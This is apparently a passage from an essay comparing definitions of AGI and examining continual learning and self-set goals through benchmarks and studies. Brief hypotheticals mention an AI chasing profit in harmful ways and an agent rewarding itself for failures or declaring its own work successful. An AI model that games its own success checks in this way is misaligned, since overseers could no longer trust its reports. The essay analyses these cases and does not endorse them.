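| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None in 2023 |
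| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None in 2023; would be superintelligence |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at writing short essays, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it did worse on most other tasks. They think Competent AGI comes closest to most earlier definitions of AGI.

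The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing has to be at least as good as that of half of all literate, fluent adults. This makes the levels harder to reach than they sound. Hardly anyone matches the median radiologist, the median tax lawyer and the median translator in all three skills, so if the list of tasks included many specialised skills, no human would count as Competent. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring what well-educated individuals frequently know, not everything such people know collectively.

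Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system has to pass. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the levels with making generality explicit, but objects that there is no fixed procedure for revising them or choosing benchmarks, which leaves these decisions to DeepMind, the laboratory that wrote the framework. DeepMind has already renamed one level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". That was harmless, but changing the tasks could move a system to a higher or lower level.

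The levels require a system to be able to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues argue that this is necessary because developers can't prepare a general system for every possible use. They don't specify how long the system must retain what it learns.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. This scale describes how people use a system. A very capable system makes more autonomy possible, but its owners might still choose to use it as a tool, and it would still be an AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mention the levels of AGI when they discuss definitions that require a system to set and pursue its own goals. This is a little misleading, since none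 of the levels requires autonomy.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives a more detailed set of grades for four properties of agents: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The grades are meant to help regulators distinguish between kinds of agent, not to define AGI. Efficacy depends on both how much an agent can change and where it acts, so an agent with a small effect on the physical world gets the same grade as one with a larger effect that has to act through people. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to pursuing one simple goal, to balancing many subgoals. At the top of the scale, an agent can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague instructions.

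This scale gives goal-setting a definite but odd place, because an agent has to master every lower grade before its ability to generate goals counts. A cat chooses its own goals, but because they are simple, it would rank below a planning program that only follows orders. Learning is not one of the four properties, whereas *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) makes learning and adaptation one of the five dimensions in its survey of how to evaluate agents.

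### Minimal AGI

Legg has long described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and he now calls this threshold "minimal AGI". It compares a system with ordinary people, not experts. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) is much stricter, requiring an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

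Showing that a system isn't a minimal AGI is easier than showing that it is, because a single ordinary mental task it can't do disqualifies it, whatever else it can do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't help show that a system qualifies, because people can't typically solve famous mathematical problems. When Toby Walsh compares Astra with an eight-year-old, he is in effect objecting that it can't do something ordinary.

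Proving that a system qualifies would mean checking an open-ended list of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest letting testers keep adding new ones. If the system keeps passing, its remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter in practice. They also point out that Legg's wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people it means. This matters less for tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as remembering the previous day's conversation, than for tasks that many adults find difficult, such as long division.

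### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues like that this definition concerns what a system can do, not how it does it, and that economic value can in principle be measured. But some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. The definition also seems to count a system only once people put it to work. Morris and colleagues think the ability should be enough, even if, for example, the law prevents a system that could do a doctor's job from practising.

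"Most" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of kinds of task or to their economic value. A system might outperform people at 60 of an economy's 100 kinds of task, for example, while those 60 account for only 30% of wages. A measure based on value could shift as AI spreads. If machines made some tasks very cheap, those tasks would form a smaller share of the economy, and a system that had passed the threshold might drop below it without getting any worse. It's also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

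Other definitions use different economic measures. Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in expert surveys, as AI that can match or beat a typical person in most professions. This definition counts professions instead of economic value, and the AI only has to match a typical person. "Transformative AI" is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition depends on effects, so a narrow system could qualify if its effects were large enough, and a general system that nobody used would not. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues consider this test narrower than OpenAI's definition, and warn that a system told only to make money might do so in harmful ways.

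OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" legal consequences. Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, so OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from later systems by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The two companies reportedly defined AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. A profit test could also exclude a general system whose owner gave it away or faced cheaper competitors. Profit is still useful in a contract because accountants can measure it, while there is no agreed way to measure general intelligence.

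In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. That arrangement didn't last either. By the time OpenAI released Astra, the contract no longer had an AGI trigger.

### The argument that AGI already exists

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI had arrived because the models of 2023 were general enough to discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples. Musser adds that current models can also use other programs to make up for their weaknesses.

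Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but argue that a system also needs to perform well. In their view, a model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They therefore place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at the Emerging level. The disagreement is largely verbal, since both sides think such systems existed in 2023 but differ over whether the lowest level should be called AGI without qualification. The argument about performance has lost some of its force as models have improved. On Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, GPT-4 scored 4 of the 10 points for mathematics, and GPT-5 scored all 10.

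In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further and answer yes. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 paper and argue that current AI would have satisfied him. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think the conclusion is straightforward once we clear up some confusions, make fair comparisons and avoid biases in favour of humans. The demand for fair comparisons is reasonable because people also make mistakes and have large gaps in their knowledge, so neither failing is enough to show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

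*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). AGI has acquired more specific meanings, so a system could be generally intelligent in the sense that Turing might have recognised without being able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Turing cycles* concludes that the bigger problem is with the question itself.

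A different and less persuasive objection is that similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar intelligence. The argument is that we have to judge people by their behaviour because we don't fully understand how their minds work, whereas engineers built language models and know that training makes them predict text. But knowing what a system was trained to do doesn't tell us which abilities it developed during training. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but nobody could work out from this alone that some of them would be able to do algebra.

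Uneven performance is the most serious difficulty for the claim of human-level intelligence. If AGI only requires generality, it already exists. If a system has to match people on most mental tasks, the case is fairly strong and getting stronger. But if it has to do everything that people can typically do, one persistent gap defeats the claim. GPT-5 had a large gap, scoring zero for long-term memory storage, an ability that almost everyone has. Whether the systems of late 2026 have closed that gap depends partly on whether notes and files in a harness count as memory.

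### How the definitions treat the three markers

Whether a definition requires a marker often depends on whether it covers "any" human skill or only "most" tasks. "Any" skill includes those that need causal reasoning, even if the definition doesn't mention them, while a system can meet a definition that covers "most" tasks without doing some of the ones it is worst at. None of the definitions fully requires a system to set its own checkable goals. Burnell and colleagues come closest, because they list setting and maintaining goals among the executive functions, but they don't ask whether anyone else could verify that the system had achieved them. They also list causal problem solving, and note that a system should be able to retain new knowledge and skills over time.

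In the table, "required" means a system could not meet the definition without the ability, and "partly" means the definition requires some of what the marker involves. "Helpful" means the ability would make the definition easier to meet. These ratings are judgements about what the wording implies, and a reader could reasonably rate several differently.

| Definition | Continual learning | Self-set checkable goals | Reliable causal reasoning |
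|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Helpful: the agent must learn, but each environment counts separately | Not required: the environment supplies the reward | Helpful: the agent must learn which actions bring reward |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Required: new tasks keep arriving | Not required | Helpful |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Not required: each task starts from a blank state | Not required: the task includes the scoring rule | Helpful |
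| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Helpful: a system could learn each skill separately | Not required | Required: many human skills depend on it |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Helpful | Not required | Required: covers anything people can do |
| Ten-domain score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Partly: tests storage more than improvement | Not required: planning tasks supply the goal | Partly: some questions on everyday cause and effect |
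| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partly: must learn new skills | Not required: autonomy has a separate scale | Helpful |
| Human-level profile in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Required | Partly: must set and maintain goals | Required |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Required: people typically learn and remember | Helpful | Required: people typically reason about cause and effect |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Helpful | Helpful: the system must be highly autonomous | Helpful |
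| High-level machine intelligence | Helpful | Not required | Helpful |
| Transformative AI, or $100 billion in profit | Helpful | Not required | Helpful |
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Not required: learning from examples in the context is enough | Not required | Not required |

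## Continual learning: improving from experience without losing earlier abilities

A model that scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, can't learn continually on its own because it has nowhere to keep what it learns. It might still do so with help from the software around it, so we have to check whether the learning takes place in the model or in that software.

### Where a system keeps what it learns

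Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write one step of learning as a rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

- θₙ is the model's weights after n updates.
- sₙ is its persistent state, which is everything the system keeps outside the weights between tasks, such as notes, files and skills.
- eₙ is the experience available for the update, including records of what the system did and any feedback.
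- Uₙ is the procedure that turns all this into new weights, a new state, or both.

Suppose an agent that handles refunds finds out from a complaint that any refund over $500 needs a manager's approval. Its developers could train the model on this case, which would change θ, or the harness could save a note, which would change only s. Either method could help the agent handle the next large refund correctly. Most current products change only s. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored text in a separate database.

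People can easily read, correct or delete a note, but the note helps only if the harness finds it when it's needed and the model applies it properly. A change to the weights is available for every later answer and takes up no space in the context, but it can also affect answers unrelated to the lesson and is much harder to inspect.

An update contributes to continual learning only if it makes the system better at later tasks and leaves it about as good at earlier ones. Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to retain what was learned before stability.

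### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks tend to learn new things easily but retain old ones poorly. In 1989, researchers who trained networks on one task after another found that later training could erase what the networks had already learned, an effect that became known as catastrophic forgetting. *Transformer* reports that it is just as hard to avoid in modern language models, and that larger models may forget more.

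Even a network with two weights can show how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0.

1. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 1. Training moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. The two weights affect the output equally, so both rise to 0.5, and the output is then correct.
2. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 0, but the network gives 0.5. Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. Task B is now correct.
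3. When the network returns to task A, it gives 0.5 instead of 1.

The network was large enough to do both tasks, since weights of 0 and 1 solve both. But during step 2 the training procedure measured only the error on task B, so it did not penalize changes that ruined task A. The same thing happens on a much larger scale in a language model, where many abilities depend on overlapping sets of weights.

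People forget too, but usually more gradually. Transformer attributes this to a division of labour between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, and the neocortex, which changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

### Remedies for forgetting

One remedy is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training for a new one. If the two-weight network trains on both tasks together, its weights move to 0 and 1 and it forgets nothing. AI companies use a version of replay when they mix old data with new. They don't necessarily have to repeat all of the old data, but they have to keep some of it and pay for the extra training.

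Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Training then minimises

error on the new task + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (change in weight i)²

where λ sets how strongly to protect the old abilities. Both weights were equally important for task A. If λ and both importances are 1 and the error is squared, training on task B moves w₁ only as far as 0.25. The network then gives 0.75 on task A, where it should give 1, and 0.25 on task B, where it should give 0. It is somewhat wrong on both, although a perfect solution exists. Penalties work better when a network has many weights that the old tasks hardly use.

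Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. In the example, an extra weight of −0.5 on x₁ would correct task B without affecting task A, provided it was switched off for task A, so the system has to recognise which task it is doing. A popular method of this kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains a small set of additional weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes can change a few recipes, but it would take an absurd number of them to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

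Google has proposed more fundamental changes to how models work. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. In another design, Nested Learning, some layers change quickly and others slowly. A model built this way did better than standard ones on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model forget a little less. He thinks that to learn at a human level, a system would also have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve.

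### Similar abilities

In-context learning is part of continual learning only if the system keeps the relevant material and brings it into later contexts. A model that sees three examples of a company's date format can follow it for the rest of the conversation, but it loses what it learned when the context is gone.

Generalisation is the ability to handle new cases using what one already knows. A chess program that no longer learns generalises when it plays well in a position it has never seen, but it will be no better in its thousandth game than in its first.

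Data efficiency, which Chollet's formula rewards, means needing little experience to learn something. It is separate from retention, since a system can learn from a single example and soon forget it, or remember every lesson but need thousands of examples to learn each one. Most jobs require a reasonable amount of both abilities.

### The argument for treating it as a marker

The case for continual learning as a marker of AGI can be put as four premises:

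1. Jobs, and the environments people do them in, keep changing.
2. No training set covers all of these changes in advance. Some of the relevant information is private to one workplace, and some of it doesn't exist yet.
3. A system that can't retain lessons will therefore repeat its mistakes unless people retrain it or give it the missing information every time.
4. A system that depends on people in this way does not match a human worker.

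Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, made a similar argument in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. After spending over a hundred hours trying to build tools from language models for his own production work, he concluded that large companies were slow to adopt the models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them, not because managers were stuffy. In a summary reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, he calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues more specifically that AI systems need continual learning to learn from mistakes and develop intuitions about research.

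The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true, but it matters less if retraining is cheap and frequent. Suppose a company retrained its model every night on that day's work. The model would be frozen during the day, but the company's system as a whole would keep learning. If the retraining ran without human help, it would be part of the update procedure U, and the system would meet the definition of continual learning.

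The fourth premise matters only for definitions that compare AI with people at work. Someone who thinks generality alone is enough for AGI can accept all four premises and still say that AGI arrived years ago. The argument also isn't about how much AI will change the world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks language models would be transformational even if they never learned continually. He could be right even if they fell well short of replacing a human worker.

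### A person who cannot form new memories

An experienced lawyer who lost the ability to form new memories but kept everything she knew could still analyse a contract, find a flaw in an argument and discuss a novel. It would be odd to say that she no longer had general intelligence. If she does still have it, continual learning isn't necessary for general intelligence, and frozen weights alone don't show that a model lacks it.

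She became a lawyer by learning continually for most of her life, and a model also acquired its abilities through a long period of training before its developers froze the weights. If her past learning counts in her favour, it is hard to see why the model's should not.

She would struggle to keep her job, because she wouldn't remember her new clients or any law passed since her illness, and she would ask the same questions every morning. She could fail a test that lasted a month even if she could pass almost any that lasted an afternoon. The example counts against treating continual learning as a requirement for intelligence, but supports using it as a marker when a definition is based on human work.

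She could write things down. Transformer compares current models to Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he can't form new memories. This works badly for Leonard, but he has limited room on his skin, while a model can read the equivalent of several novels before it answers a question.

### Whether long contexts and good notes are enough

Some people think better notes and longer contexts will let models keep learning without changes to their weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to flight: engineers built aeroplanes with engines and fixed wings, without having to work out how to make wings flap. *Prosaic Continual Learning* adds that newer models are better at using notes and at ignoring irrelevant ones.

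How much context a model needs depends on the job. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, a context of 1 million tokens will fill up in about 33 days, while one of 15 million would last 500 days, which may be long enough to get to know a workplace. Images take up much more space than text. Epoch AI considers current contexts too short to support much continual learning, although it finds that they have been growing about 30-fold a year.

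*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that more context space would not solve the real problem. It distinguishes information, such as what a client said last week, from knowledge, such as a new way of understanding a subject. It argues that no system of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years of learning in between, and that no context is long enough to turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5. It also claims that a large group of human geniuses sealed away for a century would come out with entire new sciences, but that language models whose weights are frozen could not do the same just by filling their contexts.

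The essay also explains why a model can't pick up this kind of learning by imitation. Suppose a language model trains on records of another program teaching itself a video game over a million steps. That program improves because its weights change. Once the language model's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary calculations. It might imitate a beginner or an expert, but it could not go through the process that turns one into the other. This is a good reason to think that learning on such a scale needs a procedure for updating weights. The essay leaves open whether somebody could add one to a language model.

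The example of the 15-year-old is less convincing as an argument about ordinary jobs. A leading model already has an expert's knowledge of many subjects, so it is more like a 35-year-old expert who has just moved to a new company. It mostly lacks local information, which notes can supply well. A commenter on the essay asks why a system that could record and use the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks would not count as learning. The essay's answer is that a model with frozen weights would not really understand a textbook on a completely unfamiliar science. Researchers could test this prediction, but the essay gives no experiment that settles it.

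Notes are therefore more likely to be enough for a system that does existing jobs than for one that has to spend decades building a new field. Several studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether notes work well even for existing jobs.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models improve with experience and whether special memory systems help. Its six tasks range from forecasting sales to playing poker, and each is a series of problems that share a hidden pattern.

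In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The names are obscure and the formats are inconsistent. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the fraction of those 15 it doesn't use. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent also has to abandon beliefs that are no longer true.

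A strong model could score well on these tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system both with its earlier experience and from a fresh start on every problem. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare different tasks, they divide it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without)

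For example, if a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its normalised gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 25%.

| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a harness that compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
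| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

In-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the context, achieved the highest gain and generally did better than the dedicated memory systems. But Mem0 matched it on GPT-5.4, and the notepad scored slightly higher on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. The tasks also favour in-context learning because each contains only tens of problems. On longer tasks, the history would eventually outgrow the context, and the system would need a way to choose what to discard.

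The best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Agents often kept an early belief after feedback had shown it to be wrong. On a task about medical studies, the best system learned almost nothing.

Asawa and colleagues also measured stability, or how much experience helped on the first problem after conditions changed, and plasticity, or how much it helped once the agent had received feedback under the new conditions. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was best at carrying old lessons across a change, while the full history and Claude Code adapted faster afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing. The study didn't test any methods that update the weights, so its results don't show how managing context and notes compares with training.

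### Forgetting in notes and prompts

Storing an agent's lessons outside the model's weights doesn't prevent forgetting. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash and tested three methods that revise the prompts, notes or code around it.

In one experiment, the agent first practised on requests that left out necessary information, where it should have asked the user a question. It then practised on requests that included everything, where unnecessary questions counted against it. With GEPA, a method that keeps rewriting one shared set of instructions, the agent went from asking for missing information in about 5% of the relevant test conversations to asking in 29.8% after the first stage. Its accuracy on these requests improved by 15.5 percentage points. After the second stage, it asked in only 11.2% of these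 conversations, and the improvement in accuracy had shrunk to 2.5 points. New instructions had overwritten the old ones, much as training on task B overwrote w₁ in the two-weight network.

Another method, ReasoningBank, stores each lesson separately and retrieves the one whose original request most resembles the current one. This prevents overwriting, but the two kinds of request were worded almost identically. By the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind for 52% of the requests with missing information. A better search for similar wording would not fix this, because the important difference is in what the requests require.

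Across four such sequences of tasks, all three methods left the agent slightly better than at the start, by an average of 1.4 to 3.7 points, so the notes helped overall. But GEPA, which learned the most during practice, also lost the most through interference and forgetting. This weakens the idea that good notes avoid the central problem of continual learning, though they make it easier to correct, because a person can read the instructions and see which rule is missing.

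### Learning from feedback in a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) studies a setting more like an ordinary job. An agent talks to a simulated bank customer, searches about 700 policy documents and changes the customer's records. It attempts each of 97 tasks four times, trying every task once before repeating any.

The weights stay frozen, but after each conversation the agent can write a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" in an external memory. Tablan and colleagues compared an agent that had no memory, one that found out only whether it had succeeded, and one that also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

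| Condition, using Mistral Large | Average success | Tasks passed on first attempt | Tasks passed on fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, success or failure only | 10.3% | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Memory, with corrections | 17.0% | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 |

The agent without memory succeeded 6.4% of the time and did not improve from one attempt to the next. Simple verdicts raised average success to 1.6 times this baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. These improvements came from experience, without any change to the weights.

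The agent meets each task again after seeing the solution, so it may just be storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. They also found that rules written by one model helped another. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time when it used rules written by Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5's success rate rose to 31.4% with rules written by Mistral Large.

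The exchange of memories shows that the rules were not tied to one model's habits. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because both models faced the same 97 tasks and a stored answer would help either of them. On first attempts, the agent did about as well as an agent with no memory, even though its memory held lessons from many earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones. There is little sign, then, that a lesson from one task helped with a different task. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks have little in common, and acknowledge that they didn't test unseen types of task.

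The agent also didn't always retain what it had learned. Corrections helped Mistral Large solve more tasks, but after passing a task once, it passed it again only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts alone. Each condition was run only once, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Continual Learning Exam

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents could build on earlier work in longer professional projects. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer responsible for an old chip design first finds out which bug fixes affect the chip. In later assignments, the engineer uses this work to diagnose a bug, prepare patches, get security approval and write a notice for customers.

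An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and any levels it doesn't reach count as failures. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness can keep notes and skills throughout the 120 ladders. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of harness and model, passing 47.7% of the 600 levels and completing 23.3% of the ladders. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

These figures are for runs in which an agent that failed a level received feedback and could submit again. The extra submissions raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points compared with runs that allowed only one. This increase doesn't measure continual learning, because a second try could help even an agent that kept nothing afterwards. A better test would be to erase the agent's notes before each ladder and see how much worse it did. Zhao and colleagues describe this control but didn't run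 it.

They also report no human baseline, so it is unclear how bad a score of 47.7% is. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent fails the level if it misses one. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each requirement would pass such a level only 44% of the time (0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44). The last level of a ladder has about twice as many requirements as the first, so a falling pass rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent has failed to learn.

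The grader, an AI agent, agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements in a sample of 60 submissions and disagreed on about 23 requirements. A single disagreement can turn a pass into a failure, so the scores for whole levels are less certain than the scores for individual requirements.

Six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent, but only 16.8% with another called OpenClaw. Better memory or better tools could explain the difference. The exam provides good evidence that long professional projects are difficult for these agents, but much weaker evidence about how much poor learning contributes to that difficulty.

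### Five tiers of continual learning

Zhao and colleagues also divide continual learning into five tiers. Each includes the abilities of the tiers below it.

1. Fixed rules determine what the system learns from and how it stores and reuses the lessons.
2. The system makes these decisions itself while doing a familiar kind of task, and checks and revises what it has learned.
3. It adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, without people designing a new procedure for each one.
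4. It designs its own investigations to answer a research question that someone else has supplied.
5. It also chooses which research questions to pursue.

They think current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex have the abilities of the first tier and are starting to show those of the second. This seems reasonable, since the harness provides the memory but the model often determines what is written in it.

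The tiers are more useful as a scale of autonomy than as a measure of how well a system learns. The top two add the ability to do research and set goals, which is different from retaining lessons. A system that never forgot anything and mastered new fields easily would remain at the third tier if it couldn't design an experiment. The lower tiers also don't specify how much a system must improve or how long it must remember.

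### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights change θ directly. They gave the model its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could write code to examine and alter its weights, then compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to decide on each change by reasoning about what was going wrong.

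In the main experiment, the model also received the result of one test on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit an edit. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. The edit added 0.5 to one setting in many of the model's layers, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered.

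The experiment shows that a model can diagnose a fault in its own behaviour and make a lasting correction without a training run or a note to consult later. The correction also helped with new problems of the same kind. Making such a correction seems to require a fairly capable model, since a version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

It is much weaker evidence of continual learning. The model seems mainly to have stopped getting stuck, which let it make better use of mathematical ability it already had. Each session also started from the original weights, so a new edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. In terms of the update rule, the model produced several versions of θ₁ but never reached θ₂, so there was no second update that could damage what the first had taught. The unseen problems were also mathematical, so they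 didn't test whether the edit harmed unrelated abilities.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a copy of itself in which they had replaced a small block of weights with random noise. The copy could solve nothing. The model located the damage and raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged version. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested the repair only on written problems. The diagnosis is impressive, but the repair didn't add any new abilities.

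*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the method to agents that act in an environment, and reports that they improved steadily over several rounds of edits, completing more tasks in fewer steps. This is partial evidence that edits can accumulate, which the mathematics experiment did not show. For this to count as continual learning in the full sense, the agents would also have to keep abilities that these tasks don't use, such as translating a letter or solving an equation.

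## Self-set checkable goals: choosing what to pursue and knowing whether it was achieved

A system that remembered every lesson could still depend on people to tell it what to learn. The *Continual Learning Exam* puts choosing research questions in the highest of its five tiers, and some researchers think a system can't be generally intelligent without some such ability. To judge whether a system has it, we need to know whether the system itself chose the goal and whether others can check that it succeeded.

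### Given, inferred and chosen goals

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to manage its orders. If the owner tells the agent to send every parcel within two days, the owner has given it a goal. If the owner only forwards complaints about late parcels, the agent may infer the goal of speeding up deliveries. If the agent notices that customers keep returning one style of boot and decides to find out why, it has chosen a goal itself.

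Inferring a goal can take a lot of intelligence, but there is a right answer, which is whatever the owner wanted. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are similar, since they come without instructions but have fixed winning conditions. When an agent chooses its own goal, no right answer has been set beforehand, and the agent may choose a goal that isn't worth the effort.

Most agents choose some of their goals in a weak sense, because they choose subgoals. An agent that has to speed up deliveries, for example, might decide to compare couriers first. *Real AGI*, a forum post that proposes a demanding definition of AGI, includes "deriving and pursuing explicit, novel subgoals" in its account of autonomy. Its author says in the comments that language models already choose subgoals but need to get better at it.

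Setting one's own goals is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much the instructions leave the agent to decide. An agent told to "do something useful for the shop" has to decide nearly everything, while one told to "compare these three couriers" has little to decide. Choosing subgoals isn't enough to meet this marker, because any agent that can make a plan does that. Even people don't choose all their goals from scratch, since nobody decides to feel hunger or curiosity.

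### A goal and its test

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal for an AI system as a pair:

g = (z, R)

- z is a compact description of the goal, such as a position on a table or the sentence "put the cylinder in the drawer".
- R is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. For a position on a table, R might be 1 if the block is within a centimetre of it and 0 otherwise.

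An agent that had only the description would not know whether an attempt had worked, so it couldn't learn from the attempt.

This definition doesn't guarantee that a goal is checkable. Some of the agents in the survey learn R for themselves, and an agent that learned it badly would reward itself for failures. A goal is checkable only if some procedure can establish success without relying on the system's own word. The system may still choose the test or even write it. For example, if an agent sets out to write a program that sorts a million numbers in under a second, a computer can test this independently by running the program and timing it.

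An agent should set the test for its goal before starting, and should be able to affect the result only by doing the task. Other people should be able to repeat the test and get the same result. An agent that sets out to write a moving poem, and then declares the poem moving, has a goal but no independent test. A panel of readers would provide one, although a different panel might disagree.

### Agents that generate their own goals

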